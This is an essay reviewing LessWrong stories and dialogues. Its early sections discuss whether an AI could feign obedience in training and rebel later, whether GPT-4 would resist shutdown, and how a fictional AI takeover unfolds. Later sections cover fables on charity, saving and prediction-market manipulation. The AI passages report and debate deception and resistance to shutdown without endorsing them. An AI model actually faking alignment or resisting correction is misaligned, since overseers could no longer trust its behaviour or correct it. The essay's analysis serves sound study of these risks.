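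L Rudolf L wrote in a review of the story that fiction about AI disasters usually involves a sudden takeover, and that slow disasters need vivid descriptions too if people are to care about them. Another reviewer used the story to explain AI risk to left-leaning people who don't believe AI will ever work well. It helped more than most alternatives, but the reviewer thought it spent too long on the discovery of the planet and too little on how clumsy early AI came to replace people. These readers might have found the story more believable if companies in it had adopted AI widely while it still worked badly.

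### Simplicia and Doomimir

Zack M. Davis's dialogue "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes" (2023) is also about whether people can tell much about what an AI will do from what it says. Simplicia, an optimist, shows Doomimir, a pessimist, a conversation in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 agrees to let its user shut it down and change its goals. She takes this as progress on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Doomimir says GPT-4 is only role-playing, and that with different instructions it would claim to be a cat.

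Simplicia replies that role-play can accomplish practical tasks. She mentions SayCan, a system that uses a language model to turn "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding a sponge. The model has learned from human writing what a helpful person would do. She thinks copying human behaviour from data is a promising way to build AI that does what people want.

Doomimir asks her to imagine that someone has captured an alien and forced it to act in a play. A clever alien could learn its lines perfectly, but the director couldn't tell from its character's obedience whether the alien planned to rebel after the show. Likewise, an AI with almost any goals could learn to say what its trainers reward, so good behaviour in training doesn't reveal its goals.

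Simplicia answers that the alien had its own goals before anyone taught it to act, and it learns its lines to avoid punishment. A neural network starts with no such wishes, and training fits it to data. She accepts that a smart AI could pretend to be good and that obedience might break down in some future superintelligence. But she wants to know when that would happen and in which kinds of system, which Doomimir's general theory doesn't specify.

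A popular comment on "Alignment Implications of LLM Successes" argues that even Simplicia concedes too much. Comparing the model to an alien actress implies that a hidden agent inside it has its own aims. The commenter saw no evidence of one in GPT-4, and no sign that models had become more like hidden agents as they improved from GPT-2 onwards. All the extra intelligence seemed to go directly into predicting text.

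Another commenter replied that some prediction problems are easier for an agent. To guess a password from its scrambled form, for instance, a person could run a program that tries millions of possibilities, or pay the owner to reveal it. The first commenter pointed out that a language model can't do these things because it has to produce the next word immediately. Both have a point. But even if text prediction alone doesn't create an agent, that is less reassuring than it was in 2023, because developers now routinely give language models tools and let them work as agents.

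Simplicia's evidence has a simpler weakness. One reader noted that the user in her example only types a question about shutting GPT-4 down, when what matters is how a system acts if someone actually tries to do it. Another suggested a better test, in which researchers give a model a command that appears to delete it permanently, tell it to shut itself down and see whether it uses the command.

In "And All the Shoggoths Merely Players" (2024), Davis returns to the actress. Simplicia says it doesn't matter for safety whether an actress playing a drunk is really drunk, as long as she stays in character. Doomimir accuses her of ignoring what goes on inside the model, so she describes a small network that has learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers found that it places the numbers on a circle and adds them by a kind of rotation. With seven numbers,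 for example, 5 + 4 goes once around the circle and two steps further, giving 2.

A network could use a different method inside and still give the same answers, which supports Simplicia's view that behaviour is what counts. But addition with seven numbers has only 49 possible questions, so someone could check them all, which is impossible for the situations a powerful AI might meet. An AI that is only playing a role, like Doomimir's actress, needs just one good opportunity to stop playing it.

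In "The Standard Analogy" (2024), the character Doomimir expects AI training to produce minds that want things other than what they were selected for. Doomimir's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people don't value that above everything else, and many use contraception.

Simplicia thinks developers can do better, for example by disturbing a network's internal states during training to guard against failures nobody has foreseen. She asks why steady progress at making machines behave like people shouldn't count as progress on alignment. One commenter on a related debate suggested that human drives go astray because they depend on simple sensations such as sweetness. If so, the comparison with evolution is also weaker, because an AI that had learned the concept of helping people might carry it into new situations more reliably.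 A reader of the dialogue complained that Simplicia never seems to understand why Doomimir finds this kind of progress unconvincing.

Yudkowsky gave his own answer to people like Simplicia in "'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology" (2024). In it, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, tells the public to ignore theories and look at the record, since everyone has been paid so far. But an honest fund and a fraud that hasn't yet collapsed would both have that record, so investors can't use it to tell them apart. The analogy works against anyone who relies only on the good behaviour of past models, but less well against Simplicia, who also has an account of how training produces that behaviour.

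### Are invented events evidence?

In the first dialogue, Simplicia says she would rather read about the mathematics of neural networks than listen to parables. Her complaint applies to all of these works, because an author who believes that AI will be disastrous can always write a disaster. The cryptographer who criticized Gwern's story hoped that nobody would "generalize from fictional evidence", a phrase LessWrong users apply to people who treat a film or novel as if its events had happened.

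Adding detail to a story makes it less likely, but tends to make it feel more real. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One reader called Gwern's many links a Gish gallop, a debating trick of making more claims than anyone can check. Others thought this unfair, because the links support successive steps of a single argument. Rob Bensinger, who defended Gwern, said the criticism would be a good one if someone followed the links and found that they didn't hold up. In that case, he said, the realism would be a "dishonest magic trick", and obvious technobabble would have been better.

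A different defence is that Gwern wasn't trying to show that this takeover was likely. One commenter read the story as a reply to people who say that AI can't become dangerous for some particular reason. A single believable counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is invented, but it has to be possible. Complaints about HQU's design therefore matter more than complaints that the plot is far-fetched. A low probability for one plot also doesn't mean that the overall risk is low, since many other plots could end the same way.

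Yudkowsky's "On Fleshling Safety" (2025) renewed this argument. Two machines debate whether the primitive humans they have discovered could ever threaten them, and readers disputed whether a convenient coincidence in the plot spoils the lesson. The objection is that the coincidence lets the author punish one character for a judgement that might have been reasonable given what the machines knew. The defence is that readers can still assess the machines' reasoning before the ending, and that a bad argument for safety would be just as bad if the danger had never come. The coincidence does no harm if the lesson is about how to reason, but is a serious flaw if the lesson is that disaster is likely.

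Dialogues have an extra difficulty because the author also writes the opponent's lines. One reader gave up on "The Rocket Alignment Problem" after several exchanges between someone humble and correct and someone smugly wrong. Davis's dialogues are better in this respect because Simplicia and Doomimir each make points the other can't easily dismiss. Readers can also check whether a story's moral still holds when the setting changes. If Alfonso's engineers could launch a hundred cheap rockets and track each one, his advice to try things and steer would seem sensible, and Beth would have to explain why AI doesn't allow the equivalent of a hundred launches.

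## Stories about honesty, charity and judgement

Several stories in the Reviews are about when it is right to lie, whom to help and how far to trust a forecast. These stories have little or nothing to do with AI.

### Lies Told To Children

Yudkowsky's "Lies Told To Children" (2022) is set in a society called Civilization. The narrator entertains friends with a story about growing up in a remote village of about three thousand people. Teachers there said that the life of anything that "thinks and knows itself" is precious. Children's television taught the same lesson with aliens, whose lives mattered even if they had fourteen legs or no face.

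Nobody applied the rule to people with red hair. Adults told the children that red-haired people descended from exiled criminals and that the village had kindly taken them in. Red-haired adults swept the hallways and let others shove them aside. Children called them "dirty reds", and a teacher asked a red-haired boy whether his parents were too busy stealing books to teach him to read. When Security officers took a janitor away for good, a girl asked in class what had happened to him, and the teacher silenced her.

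The narrator is walking home when they find a red-haired man with a bleeding leg. He says Security is after him for telling someone that people like him deserve better. The narrator helps him escape, then lies about it to a Security officer. The officer eventually produces a photograph of the rescue and asks why a dirty red was worth it. The narrator answers that everyone learned in class that every sapient life is precious, and nobody gave a good reason for an exception.

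The officer smiles, and the narrator's parents rush in with hugs. Security doesn't exist, and the prejudice was part of an experiment the adults had been running on the village's children. Civilization wanted to measure children's kindness and their resistance to cruel conformity. It was also checking for a known failure in which people learn a general rule about decent treatment but don't apply it to some group. The red-haired children had oddly adult faces, a strong hint that they were small adults playing a part.

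The results would settle a conditional prediction market from twenty years earlier, on which people had staked millions of hours of labour. Bets in such a market count only if some condition holds. For example, people might bet on how kind children will be if schools adopt a new curriculum, and get their stakes back if schools never adopt it. Large policy decisions depended on how well children were turning out, and the parents thought this justified devoting a whole village to measuring it.

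The best argument for the deception is that an honest test wouldn't work. A child who knows that the officer is an actor risks nothing by defying him. Asking children whether they would protect a persecuted stranger would mostly show whether they knew the right answer, which these children had heard from their teachers for years. If the red-haired villagers were all actors, the prejudice also had no real victims.

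But the children were subjects too. They couldn't consent, their own parents lied to them for years, and the adults taught them to be cruel. The narrator is proud of having objected at an age that would have been in the top 5% twenty years earlier, received a lot of money, and now wins nearly every storytelling night. A classmate who had handed the man over would have a much worse story to tell, and would have to live with having done it. Yudkowsky's choice of narrator makes the experiment look kinder than it may have been.

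It is also unclear exactly what the test measures. The narrator cites the teachers' rule partly to prove to the officer that helping the man was obedient, so a high score could come from kindness or from taking rules literally. Either would help against the failure that worries Civilization.

In the comments, one reader argued that the lies were for Civilization's benefit, not the child's, and that by paying the children, Civilization admits the experiment harms them more than it helps them. Someone replied that this didn't follow, because the payment could simply be the children's fair share of what Civilization gained. The first reader then described that share as what the children could have negotiated. If the results are worth $1 billion and the children could have bargained for a few hundred million, Civilization owes them that much, whether or not the experiment hurt them. This seems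 a fair way to set the price, but it doesn't replace consent, since some children might have refused at any price.

Yudkowsky had also suggested that children might benefit from being fooled and working out the truth. The same reader thought this could be true on average and still go very badly for some children. The outcome would depend largely on how important the lie was, how long it lasted and whether the child had any friend who wasn't in on it. A yearly festival with a faked event that seems to break the laws of physics would do little harm and would reward children who had learned some physics. The reader added that adults already deceive children all the time, without any plan. If nobody can stop that, a few careful deceptions that end with an explanation might be an improvement.

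### The ants and the grasshopper

In "The ants and the grasshopper" (2023), Richard Ngo retells one of Aesop's fables about a dozen times, changing the facts or the ants' reasoning each time. He begins with the traditional version, in which a starving grasshopper asks some ants for food in winter and admits that it spent the summer singing. The ants turn away in disgust because they think it deserves to be hungry. Then Ngo makes the ants sympathetic. They would like to help but think that feeding the grasshopper would encourage others to put off work, until there wasn't enough food. Soon they are also a little proud of being too clever to do harm by helping, and their refusal starts to look self-serving.

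In the next version, the grasshopper did store food, but a flood washed it away. The ants feed the grasshopper generously, word spreads, and hundreds of other creatures arrive with sad stories. The ants try to help only those who can prove that they weren't at fault. Proving this takes so much paperwork that other creatures start keeping their food in large shared storehouses, which handle the paperwork for them. One year several storehouses fail and the ants nearly starve. They bring in regulations and taxes, and eventually they are so busy supervising everyone else that they produce no food.

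The ants use this imagined history to justify refusing one grasshopper, and are quietly satisfied to have a respectable excuse for keeping their food. But one ant brushes past the grasshopper and offers to bring it something at dusk, whispering, "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation."

The retellings then turn violent. After the ants refuse to help, the grasshopper huddles with other grasshoppers, and they become locusts and destroy the colony. In the next version the ants know about locusts, so they kill the grasshopper on sight, regardless of what it deserves, and feed it to their queen. Charity might have been an easy way to protect the colony, but the ants choose killing because it is more certain to work.

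Ngo then expands the fable beyond a colony and its neighbours. The ants become a civilization that has spread across the world through better logistics, and the grasshopper becomes an individualist who hopes the winners will be generous. Later, the grasshopper is the last remnant of humanity, which spent its resources on "laughter and love" when the universe was young, and the ants are colonizing galaxies in a race against rivals. The ants say that helping would go against their nature, and they don't know what they will use all their resources for.

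Ngo never calls the ants AIs, but the next version is about self-replicating space probes. The grasshopper is now a probe carrying human values under the label "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition), a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Ngo breaks off this version after a sentence.

The last retelling is set on a dead planet, where the grasshopper offers the ants a trade based on timeless decision theory. Roughly, this theory tells an agent to choose as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Two agents who understand each other's reasoning may then be able to rely on a promise that nobody will enforce. The grasshopper gives up its energy reserves and lets the ants search its mind for anything that would make their next probes more efficient. In return, the ants store its mind in compressed form, to run again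 when they can expand no further.

Ngo later published a collection of his fiction, *The Gentle Romance* (December 2025).

One reviewer praised the story for showing how different a policy can feel when someone has to carry it out, which is hard to convey in an essay. Arnold, whose work on the LessWrong team includes deciding which newcomers may join the site, said he had made himself into someone who could turn away people in need. Many of those he rejects won't find anywhere else as good for them, but he thinks the site is good because of this selection.

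Arnold also objected to Ngo moving the offer of food at dusk to an earlier point. Ngo had done this because an unlucky grasshopper has done nothing that needs forgiving. Arnold preferred the offer after the long account of bureaucracy, where it suggested that individuals can still be kind even when a large system has to follow strict rules. Ngo thought about this on and off for several years, then moved the offer back.

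### When should the ants stop saving?

The argument for putting growth before sharing troubled Arnold most. Someone had pointed out to him that if the United States had accepted slower growth a century ago to share its wealth more equally, it would be much poorer now. Over a century, an economy growing at 2% a year becomes about 7.2 times as large, while one growing at 3% becomes 19.2 times as large. But the same argument will apply again in a hundred years, and Arnold wondered when anyone would get to enjoy the results.

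One commenter answered that the future is uncertain, so the ants should always spend something now. Another replied that this doesn't necessarily follow mathematically. If stored food grows by 10% a year, with a 5% yearly chance of losing everything, each unit saved becomes 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 units on average, so the ants should keep saving. If the yearly chance of loss is 15%, the average is 0.935, and they should eat it all now. Saving everything or eating everything beats a balance as long as twice as much food is twice as good. Spending a little each year makes more sense if extra food matters less to ants that already have plenty. Even then, the second commenter said, the ants might live on almost nothing now if they expected to use resources far more efficiently later.

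Other readers doubted that competition to colonize space would eliminate kindness. One noted that lions rest for most of the day and birds perform elaborate courtship rituals, despite billions of years of competition. A reply cited the economist Robin Hanson's work on space colonization, in which the fastest colonizers win. Ngo partly agreed with both. He thought probes would face much stronger pressure towards efficiency than animals do, but wasn't sure that a small handicap would matter much.

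His doubt is reasonable if the competitors start far apart. If two civilizations expand towards each other, and one is 1% slower because it spends some resources on kindness, the slower one will have covered 49.75% of the distance between them when they meet, instead of 50%. But if both start from the same place, the slower one arrives second everywhere.

A commenter called dr_s objected more sharply to the bargain at the end, writing a sequel in which an ant deletes the grasshopper's mind as soon as the ants have what they need. A second ant protests that the trade was fair. The first replies that the grasshopper has no army and can't sue, and that taking its resources by force would have cost 30% more than tricking it. Timeless decision theory wouldn't protect the grasshopper unless the grasshopper could tell in advance whether the ants would keep their word, which it may not be able to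 do while starving.

Another commenter rejected the assumption in most of the retellings that food is scarce. In this version, the ants produce one and a half times as much food as everyone needs, so they feed the grasshopper without asking how it lost its own. They have no claims to check, and there is little reason to cheat, because nobody wants three times their share of plain food. Anyone who wants luxuries works to get them. The commenter accepted that production might fall but expected people to be happier. This is a good answer to the ants' fear of bureaucracy, though it depends on enough people still working.

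"A few more ants and grasshoppers" is a reply made up of three more fables, and is more hostile to the ants. In one, the ants' constant growth has caused the winter, and the grasshopper's singing and dancing usefully got rid of surplus. In another, the ants claim that expanding across the stars is their best chance of securing what they value. The grasshopper answers that earlier attempts to harness power-seeking systems led to slavery and genocide, and that the ants may turn into something they would hate. In the third, the grasshopper and many unhappy ants join forces to restrain the economy. They prepare for 90% of possible winters and leave time for other things, and each generation passes the job on to the next.

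One reader stopped believing the story when everyone managed to cooperate. Another thought it was unfair to the ants and assumed away the hard part, because slow growth could still end in nuclear war and a society with no growth would have to suppress its innovators. The author replied that the restrained society might last 100,000 or even a million years, and that people should weigh this against the less certain rewards of expanding.

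The arrangement would have to last 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations of 25 years each. To have even a 50% chance of lasting that long, it could have no more than about a 1 in 5,800 risk of breaking down in any one generation. The fable gives no reason to expect such reliability, but the ants have no comparable estimate for their own plan either.

### Three more stories

In John Wentworth's "Working With Monsters" (2021), Red and Judge disagree about a scissor statement, a claim so divisive that people on each side find the other side's view monstrous. They work together anyway because both would lose more by fighting. LessWrong lists the story on its *Blues & Greens (metaphor)* page with other posts about political factions. One commenter said that most of society depends on this kind of cooperation. Another objected that an ally may use the power you help them gain to hurt you later, and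 that avoiding divisive subjects favours whoever benefits from the status quo. Wentworth's argument is strongest when the joint work doesn't give either side an advantage in a later fight.

"The Redaction Machine" (2022) is about a machine that can return a person's body, including the brain, to an earlier state. The machine revives Jane, a woman from the early 21st century, who remembers sitting in a park but nothing of the decades she lived afterwards. It can undo ageing and death, but only by erasing the knowledge and memories the person has gained since. Whether this saves the older Jane or replaces her with someone she used to be depends on what makes a person the same over time.

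"The Parable of the King and the Random Process" (2023), by the user moridinamael, heads the list on LessWrong's *Parables & Fables* page. A monarch who needs to know when to plant crops asks two equally trusted advisers when heavy rain will come. One says three weeks and the other says ten years, so the monarch decides to plant in about five years, when neither expects rain. The kingdom should prepare to plant immediately if the first adviser is right, and for a long drought if the second is. moridinamael argues that when two forecasts come from different models of the world, averaging them can produce a plan that suits neither.

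### The Demon King's investments

"The Summoned Heroine's Prediction Markets Keep Providing Financial Services To The Demon King!" (2024) is a comic fantasy about a trader who controls the outcome of a bet. A heroine from Earth sets up prediction markets to help the kingdom of the Circular Citadel anticipate demon attacks. The Demon King, a woman despite the title, disguises herself, buys shares in "The Demon King will attack the Frozen Fortress" and then attacks it.

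Suppose each share pays 100 coins if the Demon King attacks and nothing if she doesn't. Traders think an attack has a 20% chance, so a share costs 20 coins. An ordinary buyer who agrees with them expects no profit. The Demon King buys 1,000 shares for 20,000 coins, spends 10,000 on a small attack and collects 100,000. She makes a profit of 70,000 coins, even if the attack achieves nothing.

The heroine limits how much each person can invest. With a limit of 100 shares, the Demon King would make only 8,000 coins on her bet, less than the cost of the attack. But in the story the Demon King gets around the limit by using disguises, and ten of them would let her buy 1,000 shares again. A higher price would be a better defence. At 90 coins a share, her gain on 1,000 shares would just cover the cost of the attack, and at a higher price she would lose money.

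One reader asked who would keep selling her these shares. Part of the answer is that the Citadel uses taxes to subsidize the market. When the heroine stops subsidizing bets that would pay for attacks, neighbouring merchant kingdoms fund them instead, because they want accurate forecasts for their trade routes. The heroine then limits the Demon King to profiting only from demon defeats, and by no more than the value of what the demons lose. This in effect insures the Demon King, who can send soldiers she wants to be rid of into a hopeless attack and recover the cost.

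She also manipulates conditional markets on whether an invasion would succeed against a given number of defenders. This is cheap when the condition is unlikely to be met, because bets are refunded if it isn't. If the chance is only 2%, a misleading bet of 10,000 coins has an expected loss of at most 200 coins. The Citadel moves troops away from the places she plans to attack. Her scheme partly backfires, because the remaining soldiers believe the market odds, which put them almost certain to win, and fight much harder.

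A trader who can control an outcome can also profit by preventing harm. The Demon King owns bonds that pay if nobody kidnaps any of the Citadel's nobles or royals. When she learns that a count plans to kidnap the prince, she has her agents stop the count.

Readers disagreed about whether the original market had really failed. One argued that the Demon King was selling her battle plans, since a jump in the share price warned the Citadel of an attack. The Citadel could then hire extra soldiers when the price was high and train new ones when it was low. Another replied that she attacked only to make money from the market. The warning is useful if she would have attacked anyway, but if she attacked because of the bet, the Citadel has helped to pay for the attack. The story partly supports both views. She has to keep attacking the cold fortress because her subjects, who live in an uncomfortably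 hot hell, would depose her if she gave up, but her profits help pay for the attacks. The market also doesn't reveal that she never expects to capture the fortress.

A reviewer recommended the story as an approachable introduction to problems that real prediction markets may face. Its author called it some of their best fiction but wasn't sure how much of its message was right. The author also hoped that LessWrong users would discuss the weaknesses of prediction markets more.
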